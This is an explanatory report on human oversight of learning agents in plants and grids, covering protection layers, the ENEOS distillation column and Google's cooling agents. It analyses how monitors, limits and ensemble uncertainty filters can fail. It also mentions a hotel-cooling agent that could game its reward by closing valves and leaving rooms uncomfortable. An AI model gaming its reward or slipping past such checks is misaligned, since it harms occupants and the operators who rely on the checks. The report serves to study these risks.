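# Overseeing learning agents in physical infrastructure and industrial control systems

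## How plants and grids are controlled, and where learning agents fit

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Refineries, power stations, waterworks, pipelines, railways and the cooling systems of large buildings depend on it. An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that runs one such plant, pipeline or grid. Engineers have traditionally written its control rules by hand. Some operators now give part of the control work to a learning agent, software that chooses actions using a policy or model learned from data. Language-model agents are also starting to appear in control rooms. Overseeing a learning agent means what people do before, during and after its actions to keep its effects on the equipment acceptable.

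Mistakes in operational technology (OT) can injure people and wreck machinery, and the usual fixes for office computers often don't apply. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that restarting a computer may not be an option because the process it controls cannot stop. Engineers plan outages days or weeks ahead. The equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office machines.

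### One control loop

A storage tank might have a shell 20 metres high and hold about 10,000 cubic metres. Liquid enters through a pipe with a valve, and pumps draw it out at the rate the next part of the plant needs. The operator wants the level to stay at a target of 15 metres, called the setpoint.

A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint, computes a valve position from the difference, and sends it to an actuator, the motor or air-driven piston that moves the valve. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. Using the measured result to set the next action is called feedback, and a loop with feedback is a closed loop. In an open loop, the output follows established settings regardless of the result, and in manual mode, people do all the controlling.

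Suppose 600 cubic metres an hour flow in and out, and then the outflow drops to 480. Each metre of this tank holds 500 cubic metres, so the surplus would raise the level by 24 centimetres in an hour if the valve stayed put. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the usual choice here, corrects this with a rule that fits on one line, where e is the setpoint minus the measured level:

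valve position = base position + Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

The proportional term closes the valve a little as soon as the level passes 15 metres. Alone, it would leave the level permanently slightly too high, because it holds the valve partly closed only while some error remains. The integral term adds up the error over time and keeps adjusting the valve until inflow matches the new outflow and the level is back at 15 metres. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes a constant for each term. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) notes that PID controllers dominate this kind of work but are hard to tune when the process is complex or changes over time. That difficulty is one reason to consider learned control.

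Loops can also be nested. The level controller might send its output as a flow setpoint to a faster loop, which moves the valve. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

### From the tank to the control room

The computer that runs the tank's loop is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged local machine that reads sensors and drives valves, motors or breakers in a fixed cycle. A distributed control system (DCS) connects many such controllers with the operator stations across a whole plant, sends setpoints to the controllers and collects data from them. Operators monitor the process and change setpoints on a screen called the human-machine interface.

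Pipelines and grids cover too large an area for a distributed control system (DCS), so they use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A control centre polls distant sites, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and a remote terminal unit (RTU) at each site returns data and carries out commands. Electricity supply needs both systems. A DCS runs the power station, SCADA runs the network, and the two exchange data so that output meets demand. If the communication links fail, operators may be unable to see the state of the equipment (loss of view) or to command it (loss of control).

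Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to sort these devices and networks by their distance from the physical process. In December 2025, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) published joint guidance that lists established and potential uses of AI at each level.

| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train models or to identify significant deviations |
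| 1: local controllers | PLCs, RTUs | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommending actions to operators |
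| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office systems for business processes | Language models and AI agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and office data for performance and threats |

Nearly every entry concerns monitoring, predicting or recommending. Only the Level 1 entry comes close to moving equipment, and it refers to small models trained beforehand. The agencies place language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the OT network. An agent that picks setpoints or valve positions for a running plant has more direct control than most of these examples describe.

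### What stands between a disturbance and an accident

If the tank's inlet valve sticks open while the outlet pumps are idle, liquid enters at 1,200 cubic metres an hour and the level rises 4 centimetres a minute. The tank's dimensions and this flow come from a worked example in the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which British industry and regulators wrote after a fuel tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot.

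Process design is the layer that works without reacting to anything. The tank's width and the pipe's capacity determine how fast the level can rise, and the empty height above the normal level determines how much time there is to respond before the tank overflows.

Normal control continuously corrects small disturbances within seconds or minutes. Trouble also often starts there. Kenexis's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a training course from a safety-engineering consultancy, assumes that an ordinary control loop fails about once in ten years. *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator (HSE), distinguishes ordinary automatic control, which works within normal operating limits, from a separate function that detects the onset of a hazard and ends it, which works within safe operating limits.

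If normal control fails, an alarm sounds at 19.72 metres. The worked example allows the operator five minutes to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and act, during which the level rises 20 centimetres. One company in the same report allows ten minutes for its tanks, a conservative value based on timed emergency exercises. Kenexis counts an operator as a protection layer only where about 20 minutes are available, which in this tank would mean a rise of 80 centimetres. The Kenexis figure is presumably longer partly because it has to cover alarms of every kind, whereas closing one remotely operated valve is a simple response. The Buncefield Standards Task Group, in its 2007 report of the same title, also warns that operators may hesitate to order a shutdown for which they could later be criticised.

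At 19.92 metres the safety instrumented system (SIS) takes over. It has separate sensors, logic and valves, used only to bring the process to a safe state. Engineers grade the reliability of each of its functions by a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. In the worked example, the SIS has two minutes to stop the flow completely, in which time the level rises 8 centimetres. The two minutes include time for someone in the control room to close another valve if the automatic trip fails.

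A relief valve opens as soon as pressure overcomes its spring, without power or software. It is among the stronger layers of protection on a sealed pressure vessel, and Kenexis gives it ten times the credit of an operator answering an alarm, provided it is large enough for the hazard. It does not help against overfilling, where liquid that reaches the roof is likely to escape through the vent there.

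The last safeguard is emergency response, which includes the retaining wall around the tank (a bund), evacuation and the fire service. People act within minutes, but the response can last for days.

Most of these layers failed together at Buncefield on 11 December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites in England and Wales, describes the accident in its official account, *Buncefield*. At 03:05 the gauge on Tank 912 stuck while petrol kept flowing in. The tank's three alarms all took their reading from that gauge, so none could sound. A separate high-level switch should have closed the inlet valves, but it was inoperable because the contractors had left off a padlock that held its test lever in the working position. They apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and just after 06:01 the vapour exploded.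 The blast injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. The fire burned for five days, and the bund leaked.

The tank overflowed two and a half hours after its gauge froze, about thirty times as long as the worked example allows an operator. The staff had time to respond but no warning, because they relied on alarms that depended on the faulty gauge. The Task Group notes that the recorded level stayed constant while about 550 cubic metres an hour flowed in, a contradiction that comparing the two readings would have exposed. A learning agent using that gauge would have received the same false level, as would anyone supervising the agent from the same screen.

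### Where learning agents fit

Learning agents mostly belong in the normal-control layer or in advising operators on it. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, foresee AI inside a safety instrumented function only in rare cases. Sensors and valves cause most failures of ordinary control systems, according to experience cited by the Process Safety Leadership Group. Replacing the logic between them with a learned policy doesn't remove those failures, and the policy can add its own.

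Many of these agents come from reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find a control policy, a rule that maps any state of the process to an action. At each step the agent receives the state (for the tank, its level and flows), picks an action (a valve position), and gets a score, which might penalize distance from the setpoint and energy use. Over very many steps, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to improve the total score over time, so an action that scores badly now can still be right if it leads to better scores later. Nobody has to write down the equations of the process, but the algorithm needs experience to learn from. Because an untrained policy should not control a live plant, much of that experience comes from simulators or recorded data.

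A learning agent can go wrong because of its reward or its training data. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built an agent for hotel cooling that sets the position of chilled-water valves every five minutes. They give it no reward for using less energy than its target, because it could then earn reward by closing a valve and leaving the room uncomfortable. Their first version trained in a simulator built from the building's logs, where open valves coincided with hot rooms because the old controller opened valves in response to heat. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation but not the cooling effect of opening a valve.

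Agents differ in who carries out the action. In advisory mode, the agent recommends and a person acts. In closed-loop mode, the agent's outputs go to the equipment without a person approving each one. This is a narrower meaning of "closed loop" than the feedback sense above. So far, the hotel agent runs only in shadow mode, on 104 units, which means that software logs its outputs but never executes them. Shadow running shows how far the agent would depart from the existing controller, but not how the rooms or the energy bill would change, so Ali and colleagues make no claim about either.

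They also differ in whether they keep learning. A frozen policy does not change unless engineers replace it, so tests made before installation still apply. Its weakness is drift, the gradual change in equipment, sensors or data that makes a learned model less accurate. A policy that keeps learning can adapt to such changes, but last month's tests were made on a version that is no longer running. This fits poorly with normal practice in OT, where NIST says engineers must test software changes thoroughly and introduce them in increments. The hotel agent's second version trains at 02:00 every night, with up to 10,000 updates. An evaluator then scores the candidate on held-out days, and software can install it between two decisions. Engineers can restore an earlier version by copying a file. Changes that used to be occasional and supervised become routine and nightly, and they depend heavily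 on the automatic scoring.

The remaining difference is whether the agent chooses setpoints or drives valves directly. An agent for the tank could choose a level of 14 or 16 metres and leave the valve to the PID loop. Bloor and colleagues describe several ways to combine agents with conventional control, including agents that tune a PID controller and agents that set economic targets for a conventional controller, which then enforces the constraints. One reason to combine them is that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee stability or exact setpoint tracking. However, the conventional loop does not protect against a bad setpoint. If the agent chose 19.9 metres, the loop would hold the tank above its alarm and 2 centimetres below the emergency trip.

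### What oversight consists of

Oversight of an agent in a plant has five parts: setting limits beforehand, watching, intervening, falling back and reviewing afterwards.

Limits work best in fixed logic outside the learned part. An interlock, for example, blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds. In the hotels, no command may move a valve by more than 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, and learning cannot change that rule. A shut valve therefore takes ten cycles, or 50 minutes, to open fully. However, limits don't transfer from one machine to another. The same rule on the tank's inlet valve would slow an emergency closure just as much, and with no outflow, the level would rise by roughly another metre before the valve shut.

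Monitoring an agent means comparing its actions and the sensor readings with what should be happening. Fuel depots have long had people check each other's work, with discouraging results. The Process Safety Leadership Group finds little benefit in a check if the checker can see only what the first person could, and adds that people may take less care when they know a check will follow. Both problems plausibly apply to an operator watching an agent. Myklebust and colleagues propose a separate monitoring component that analyses the agent's inputs and outputs and reports to a human supervisor.

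Intervening means changing or stopping an action in progress, which requires enough time to act. In the tank example, an operator has minutes. In a loop that cycles in milliseconds, nobody can veto individual actions, so a person can only intervene by switching the agent off.

A fallback controller is the conventional control that takes over when someone switches the agent off or a check rejects its output. NIST describes a sequence with more stages, from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators are more involved, and then to fully manual operation. The last stage assumes that someone on shift can still run the plant by hand. The condition that triggers the switch matters as much as what takes over. The hotel system automatically removes its agent from control once the agent's measured rate of violations reaches 60 per cent, a threshold that may be tolerable for room temperature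 but would be far too high for a fuel tank.

Reviewing an agent's performance afterwards requires records and, preferably, a baseline that the agent cannot influence. Ali and colleagues plan to measure energy savings against a separate model's estimate of what the old controller would have used. This model receives no signals from the agent.

Engineers developed these practices for controllers whose rules they could read. The tank's PID rule has three constants and will behave the same way tomorrow as it did in testing yesterday. A learned policy's rule is encoded in thousands of numbers. The policy may act strangely in states missing from its training data, and in some designs it changes overnight. We can examine the public record of deployments, accidents and attacks to see which of the five parts of oversight still work when the controller is learned.

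## The ENEOS Materials distillation column run by reinforcement learning

Since January 2022, a reinforcement learning agent has controlled two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. ENEOS Materials uses the column to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, built the agent and supplies the distributed control system (DCS) it works through. The two companies have described in some detail how operators handed control of the valves to the agent, so the column is a good first example of how people oversee a learned controller in practice.

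### Two valves, every 15 minutes

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point. Heat boils the mixture at the bottom, and the substance that boils more easily rises and leaves at the top. In the Yokkaichi column, the boiling points are close together, so small disturbances can spoil the product. Some of the heat is waste heat from other processes, which is cheap but variable, and steam supplies the rest. The operators wanted to keep the liquid level steady and use as little steam as possible, but these aims interfere with each other because extra heat boils off liquid and shifts the level. Sudden changes in air temperature from rain or snow can also upset the column.

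Operators dealt with this by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. That figure comes from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored report on a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials.

In *"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa's interview with the production team, staff say the plant had already tried and failed to automate the valves by conventional means, with the DCS and with advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model of the process to send setpoints to PID loops. According to Yokogawa (2022), PID control works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and APC works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in the raw material. Yokogawa was selling the alternative, but Sakura's team deliberately left alone the loops that already worked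 and looked for one that still needed constant attention.

Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the column already made good product most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets. The plant mainly stood to save steam and its operators' time.

### How FKDPP learns

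The agent's algorithm is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed it from a method for training robots with many moving joints, as Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan explains in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). They introduced it in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) and tested it on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) uses the same simulated plant and describes its eight sections, from the raw-material feed to the final separation. The plant recycles unused ethylene and acetic acid, so a disturbance in one section can pass through the others and return to it.

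*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the components of a close variant of the algorithm. "Factorial" means that the algorithm splits up the choice of action. An agent that controls five valves with ten possible settings each has 100,000 combinations to evaluate, but only 50 settings if it treats each valve separately. For two such valves the numbers are 100 and 20, so this part of the method probably matters less at Yokkaichi than in a whole plant.

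The "kernel" measures how similar two states are. The algorithm uses it to estimate how good an action would be in a new state, based on similar states in its training data. Zhu and colleagues use a fast approximation because exact comparisons require much more computation when a plant has many sensors. With the most common kernels, similarity falls towards zero as a state gets further from the training data, so the estimate is based on less and less evidence.

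Dynamic policy programming is the learning rule. In each round, the algorithm looks for a new policy that maximises

expected total reward − (1/η) × departure from the previous policy

where η is a positive constant. A small η makes departures costly, so the policy changes slowly and a few misleading trials can't throw it far off course. Zhu and colleagues credit this rule with stable learning even when samples are scarce. On the simulated plant, their agent learned without a model of the process and performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller.

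Performing "about as well" is a modest result, but a learned policy has other advantages. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey, notes that a learned policy does most of its computation in advance, whereas a model-based optimiser has to solve a problem while the plant runs. That problem can become too large to solve in time when the optimiser must also allow for uncertainty.

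People still have to specify the reward. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who helped develop FKDPP, calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning.

Yokogawa emphasizes how quickly FKDPP learns. In *Smart control, real impact*, Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, report stable control of simulated distillation within about 30 learning iterations. They contrast this with the seven to eight months that an APC project takes, which compares learning in simulation with a whole project. Gopalakrishnan puts a typical FKDPP deployment at one to two years, and the Yokkaichi project needed 18 months to reach the end of its first autonomous run. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* attributes much of the time it takes to get such algorithms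 working to trial-and-error tuning, while at Yokkaichi a good part of the time went into checking.

### The handover

The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the agent on it.

Engineers then tested the model on records from the real column. The test set covered a year of plant data, according to a collection of worked examples from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency. Yokogawa says the reviewers wanted to know whether the control was stable, what the model did when the plant had problems, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers found a behaviour hard to explain or could not see a clear energy benefit, they went back to training.

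Old records show how the column responded to the operators' valve movements, but they can't show how it would have responded to a movement nobody made. This limits their use here, because some of the agent's later movements surprised the operators.

The next stage filled part of the gap by running the agent in advisory mode for six months. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. Unlike the hotel agent in shadow mode, this agent affected real equipment, though a person checked every step. Engineers could see how the column responded to its choices, and operators had time to get used to them. But operators also filtered out the recommendations they distrusted, so engineers would have learned least about those. In closed-loop mode, nobody would be there to reject them.

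When the agent moved to closed-loop mode, rule-based limits constrained its outputs, and the DCS alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned, and operators could switch it off at any time. Donepudi and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the model runs on a separate station at about the supervisory level of the plant network and exchanges data with the DCS. The model can therefore be replaced without replacing the DCS.

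Japanese safety authorities treat the step from advice to direct control as significant. The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, set stricter requirements for direct control when a wrong output could injure someone without killing or disabling them. If a person judges each recommendation, the company can use a simple table to decide how strictly to manage the model's quality. If the outputs act directly on the plant, the company must formally assess all the safety-related systems involved. The guidelines include the butadiene plant as a case study, but in its advisory form, so they do not cover the direct control used on the column since 2022. JSR did its own safety evaluation of direct control.

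### Thirty-five days, then four years

The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. During that time, no operator took over the valves and the column made no off-spec product. At the old rate, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments. ENEOS had aimed for at least 30 days before a planned shutdown, and the run ended because maintenance was due.

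In the Yokogawa interview, a member of the production team recalls that several operators telephoned during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it operated the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over during the run, so the agent evidently kept running after every call.

The interview doesn't record what the operators were told when they called, and the agent may well have been right each time. Still, some operators felt they should ask before stopping the agent, even though they were formally free to stop it at any time. The trial's success depended on nobody doing so. The Buncefield task group warned of a similar hesitation over shutdowns.

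A harder problem is recognising the agent's mistakes. Before the agent was introduced, an odd valve movement was a reason for concern. Now staff say that the agent sometimes makes movements no human would think of, and that they learn from watching it. If odd movements are part of the benefit, operators need some other way to recognise a bad one. The team says operators now feel comfortable with the agent, but that doesn't show whether they could spot a mistake.

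The agent resumed operation after the shutdown, and the companies agreed on permanent use in March 2023. By then it had handled outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year. Yokogawa reported that the column used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. The production team says the model works within 5 per cent of the target level, and would like to narrow that to about 2 per cent. In his 2026 talk, Sakura said the agent had been in routine production for more than four years without model-related problems.

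The public accounts don't quite agree about which model produced these results. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. In the later interview article, Yokogawa writes that a new, more stable version, which drew on data from the first run, started in April 2022 after the maintenance shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, or "could remain in use" may mean only that the old model would have worked. If the article is right, the 35-day run and the year-round results came from different versions. The Liaison Council tells companies to update a model when equipment or operating procedures change, so replacing it would have followed that guidance.

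The agent appears to be a frozen policy that engineers occasionally replace, unlike Google's cooling agents, which keep learning while they run. Donepudi and colleagues describe FKDPP as "constantly learning", but the process they outline is to train a model, validate it and then install it. The team at Yokkaichi is building another version and plans to return to the current one if the new one does not work well.

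### Several agents at Fadhili

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger deployment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP agents control the removal of acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. In the usual process, a liquid containing amines absorbs these gases in one column. Steam then heats the liquid in a second column to drive the gases off, and pumps return it to the first column.

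The deployment sequence resembled the one at Yokkaichi. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the existing control system with its safety functions. They then introduced the agents in three phases, one part of the unit after another, until the agents controlled the core of the process. In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent, electricity use fell by around 5 per cent, and manual intervention dropped significantly. A detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa published these figures. The announcement doesn't give the number of agents, the length of the measurement period or the baseline. The savings probably overlap, since circulating less amine leaves less liquid to pump and heat.

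Using several agents creates a difficulty that the Yokkaichi column didn't have. If one agent cuts the flow of amine while another cuts the steam, each change might be harmless alone, but together they could leave too much acid gas in the product. The first agent's action is a disturbance to the second. How well the agents handle this depends on how they coordinate, which the sources describe differently. Yokogawa's announcement describes the agents as "coordinated", while Gopalakrishnan says in one place that they complement each other and in another that they are "working independently". Testing each agent alone is therefore not enough, but bringing them in by phases at least lets engineers see how a new agent affects the ones already running.

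### What the figures can support

Nearly all the evidence about both plants comes from Yokogawa and its customers, and nobody clearly outside the project has checked the results. Masataka Masutani of ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa's Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the trial, had also served together on the committee that wrote guidelines on AI reliability for Japan's industry ministry. Such overlap is common in a specialised field, and people who run these plants should help write the rules. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, another Yokogawa vice president, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that the industry needs third-party guidelines.

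A footnote to the 2023 announcement defines the baseline for the 40 per cent steam saving as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure may not apply to all the heat the column uses, let alone to the whole plant. Yokogawa also doesn't say there whether it adjusted for differences in weather, feed or production rate between the periods it compared. Such adjustments probably wouldn't eliminate a saving this large, but they could reduce it.

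Manual control is a fair baseline for ENEOS because it is what the plant had. Comparing the agent with it gives less evidence about whether the column needed reinforcement learning in particular, because any controller that acts continuously on both valves has an advantage over a busy person who returns to them every 15 minutes. The plant's failed attempts with APC are evidence in the agent's favour, though we don't know how much effort went into them. In the published simulation, Zhu and colleagues compared their agent with a strong model-based controller, and the two performed about equally well.

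The absence of off-spec product is even weaker evidence, at least for the first run. The column rarely made any before, and Hasegawa himself describes the quality in those 35 days as equal to an average period of normal operation.

Four years without model-related problems is more impressive. It is good evidence that the agent copes with ordinary weather, feed changes and maintenance, but poor evidence about rare events. If serious faults occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/T. Four years without a serious fault therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above roughly 0.75 a year, or one fault every 16 months. To show in this way that the agent fails less than once in ten years, the usual assumption for an ordinary control loop, ENEOS would need 30 fault-free years with no changes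 to the model or the column.

The term "model-related" also leaves out some failures that involve the agent. If a level gauge stuck and the agent responded by moving the valves in a harmful direction, that would presumably count as an instrument fault.

Sakura answers this well by saying that the model "was never the only safety barrier". If alarms, interlocks and a separate safety system can stop a dangerous sequence, the plant needs confidence in those layers rather than decades of data on the agent. Engineers have established ways of getting that confidence.

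How far the answer applies depends on details missing from the companies' accounts. One is whether the protective systems have their own level sensors or share the agent's. Another is how often the agent has pushed the column into an alarm or an interlock, since a protective system that has to act more often has more chances to fail. The form of the limits also matters, because a separate limit on each valve would still let the agent choose a bad combination of two permitted positions.

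The last resort is to switch the agent off, and the production team is relaxed about that because they can return to normal DCS operation. But on this column, normal operation meant a skilled person adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, so the fallback depends on having such a person available. Masutani named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry pressures that make such automation welcome, and after more than four years of automatic running, some operators on shift may never have had to control the level by hand.

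## Google's cooling agents, which keep learning while they run

Unlike the policy at Yokkaichi, the cooling agents of Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind keep training on data from the equipment they run. Their mistakes usually cause hot servers or uncomfortable buildings rather than fires, which probably made it easier to let them learn while running and to publish what went wrong.

### From advice to direct control

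Google's first system only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from thousands of sensors to predict a site's power usage effectiveness, which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation wouldn't push the site past its operating limits. In a live test, the site used up to 40 per cent less energy for cooling when the recommendations were switched on.

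Operators learned from the advice, for example, that spreading the load over more machines could save energy. But they found that carrying it out took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) gives this as the origin of direct control. The complaint points to a general weakness of advisory mode. Much of the gain comes from adjusting many settings often, and every adjustment takes somebody's time. At the five-minute interval of the later system, an operator would have to carry out 288 rounds of advice a day.

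In the 2018 system, cloud software reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends the chosen action to the data centre. Google lists eight safety mechanisms. Two of them screen actions before they reach the equipment. Uncertainty estimation discards low-confidence actions, and two-layer verification checks the chosen action against the operators' limits in the cloud and again in the local control system. While the agent runs, Google continuously monitors for broken limits and maintains constant communication between the cloud and the site. The other four cover the switch away from AI control. The system automatically fails over to a neutral state if the agent breaks a limit, the transfer is gradual to avoid jolting the equipment, conventional rules serve as a backup, and a human override always takes precedence.

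These eight cover limits, monitoring, intervention and fallback fairly well, but none of them tests a newly trained model before it takes over, which matters a great deal for an agent that keeps learning.

The energy needed per unit of cooling was 12 per cent below its historical level when direct control began and about 30 per cent below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the training set, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. That may well be the main cause, but their graph can't separate its effect from those of other causes. Each point is a trailing twelve-month figure that mixes old and recent performance, and the weather also changed. One operator was impressed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water, a saving that depends on the season.

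Google kept the agent within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Each time the range widened, the agent would operate in conditions for which it had less data.

Later accounts disagree about how much the system now does alone. *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025), an analysis for the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute, describes autonomous adjustments every five minutes. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that people review and carry out the system's recommendations, which fits the 2016 system better than the 2018 one.

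### How BCOOLER chooses an action

The most useful public account is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which describes a related agent called BCOOLER. The researchers tested it outside Google's data centres, on the cooling plants of two commercial sites, with the building-equipment company Trane. BCOOLER's core algorithm resembles the one in the data centres.

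Such a plant chills water and pumps it around the building to absorb heat. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move the heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Hand-written rules normally determine which machines run and at what setpoints. BCOOLER replaces most of those rules. It reads 50 sensor values, which engineers picked from 176, and sets 12 quantities, including the chillers' temperature setpoints, the water flow, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps in use. Its reward for each five-minute step is the negative of the energy the plant uses.

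The agent also had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. Software can enforce an action limit exactly. If a chiller's setpoint must lie between 40 and 52°F (4 and 11°C), the agent never proposes a value outside that range. A maximum water temperature is harder to enforce because it also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building, so the agent has to predict whether an action will break the limit.

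At every step, the software generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the action limits. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the 24 readings that have limits over the same period. The software discards combinations that might push a reading past its limit. It normally picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagree. It has to do all this within a minute.

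In 5 per cent of steps, or about 14 times in a full day of control, the software explores by favouring combinations that look promising but uncertain, because trying them produces informative data. These combinations still have to pass the same filter on future readings. Every day, the networks retrain on the data collected so far, and a new policy replaces the previous one.

Exploration on live equipment can be short if the task is narrow enough. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) report in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* that another Google agent safely regulated temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration.

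### When all ten networks are wrong

The filter keeps an action only if

μ + α × σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten networks' predictions, σ is their standard deviation (how far they disagree), and u is the limit. The constant α sets how cautious the filter is. Luo and colleagues used α = 1.

Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 45°F, and consider two made-up candidates. For candidate A, the networks predict a peak of 44.2°F with a standard deviation of 0.5°F. The filter adds these to get 44.7°F and keeps A. For candidate B, the networks predict 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.9°F, which gives 45.5°F. The filter discards B even though the average prediction is within the limit, because the prediction is uncertain enough that the water might exceed 45°F.

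For candidate C, all ten networks predict close to 43.5°F, with a standard deviation of 0.1°F. The sum is 43.6°F, so C easily passes the filter. If C actually brings the water to 46°F, the filter has given no protection.

BCOOLER's ten networks can easily agree on a wrong answer because they have the same structure and learn from the same records. They differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they receive the data. If a thermometer read low for a month, all ten would learn from the false readings. A larger α doesn't solve this. It would have to exceed 15 to reject C, and at that level the filter would add 7.5 degrees to the prediction for A and reject almost every useful action too.

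Searching 100,000 combinations for the one with the lowest predicted energy use makes the problem worse, because the search is most likely to pick combinations whose energy use or temperature the networks underestimate. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closely related danger that a learned estimate of an action's value can be too high outside the training data.

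The safety margin is small even when the networks work well, because σ measures only how much they disagree, which leaves out how far a sudden change in weather or load might move the temperature. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an action that barely passed the filter would break the limit about one time in six.

Luo and colleagues designed the agent to respect the limits on readings "if the prediction model is correct", and added manual rules where it wasn't. They had considered penalizing violations in the reward instead, but found it very hard to get anyone to specify penalty values. Some evidence supports their decision to keep the limits outside the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, cites an agent that first imitated an existing controller and then had its actions corrected by a separate step.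 This agent broke temperature limits far less often than one that relied on penalties.

### Three months of alternating days

BCOOLER ran for three months at each of two sites. One was a university's cooling plant, and the other served a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Control alternated daily between the agent and Trane's conventional controller. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every switch, to avoid attributing one controller's effects to the other, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load.

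This is a much better comparison than a historical baseline. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the test, so the saving over an average plant might be larger. The saving was smallest in hot weather with a high load, perhaps because the machines were then running near full capacity and the agent had few choices.

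The result for the limits is less precise. BCOOLER kept the readings within them most of the time, at a rate Luo and colleagues call comparable to the conventional controller's. Both controllers broke some limits that people had set too tight. The rates are averages over one of the two experiments, and they don't distinguish half a degree for five minutes from three degrees for an hour. That hardly matters in an office, but the size of the excursion would be critical for the fuel tank, which has 20 centimetres between the alarm and the emergency trip.

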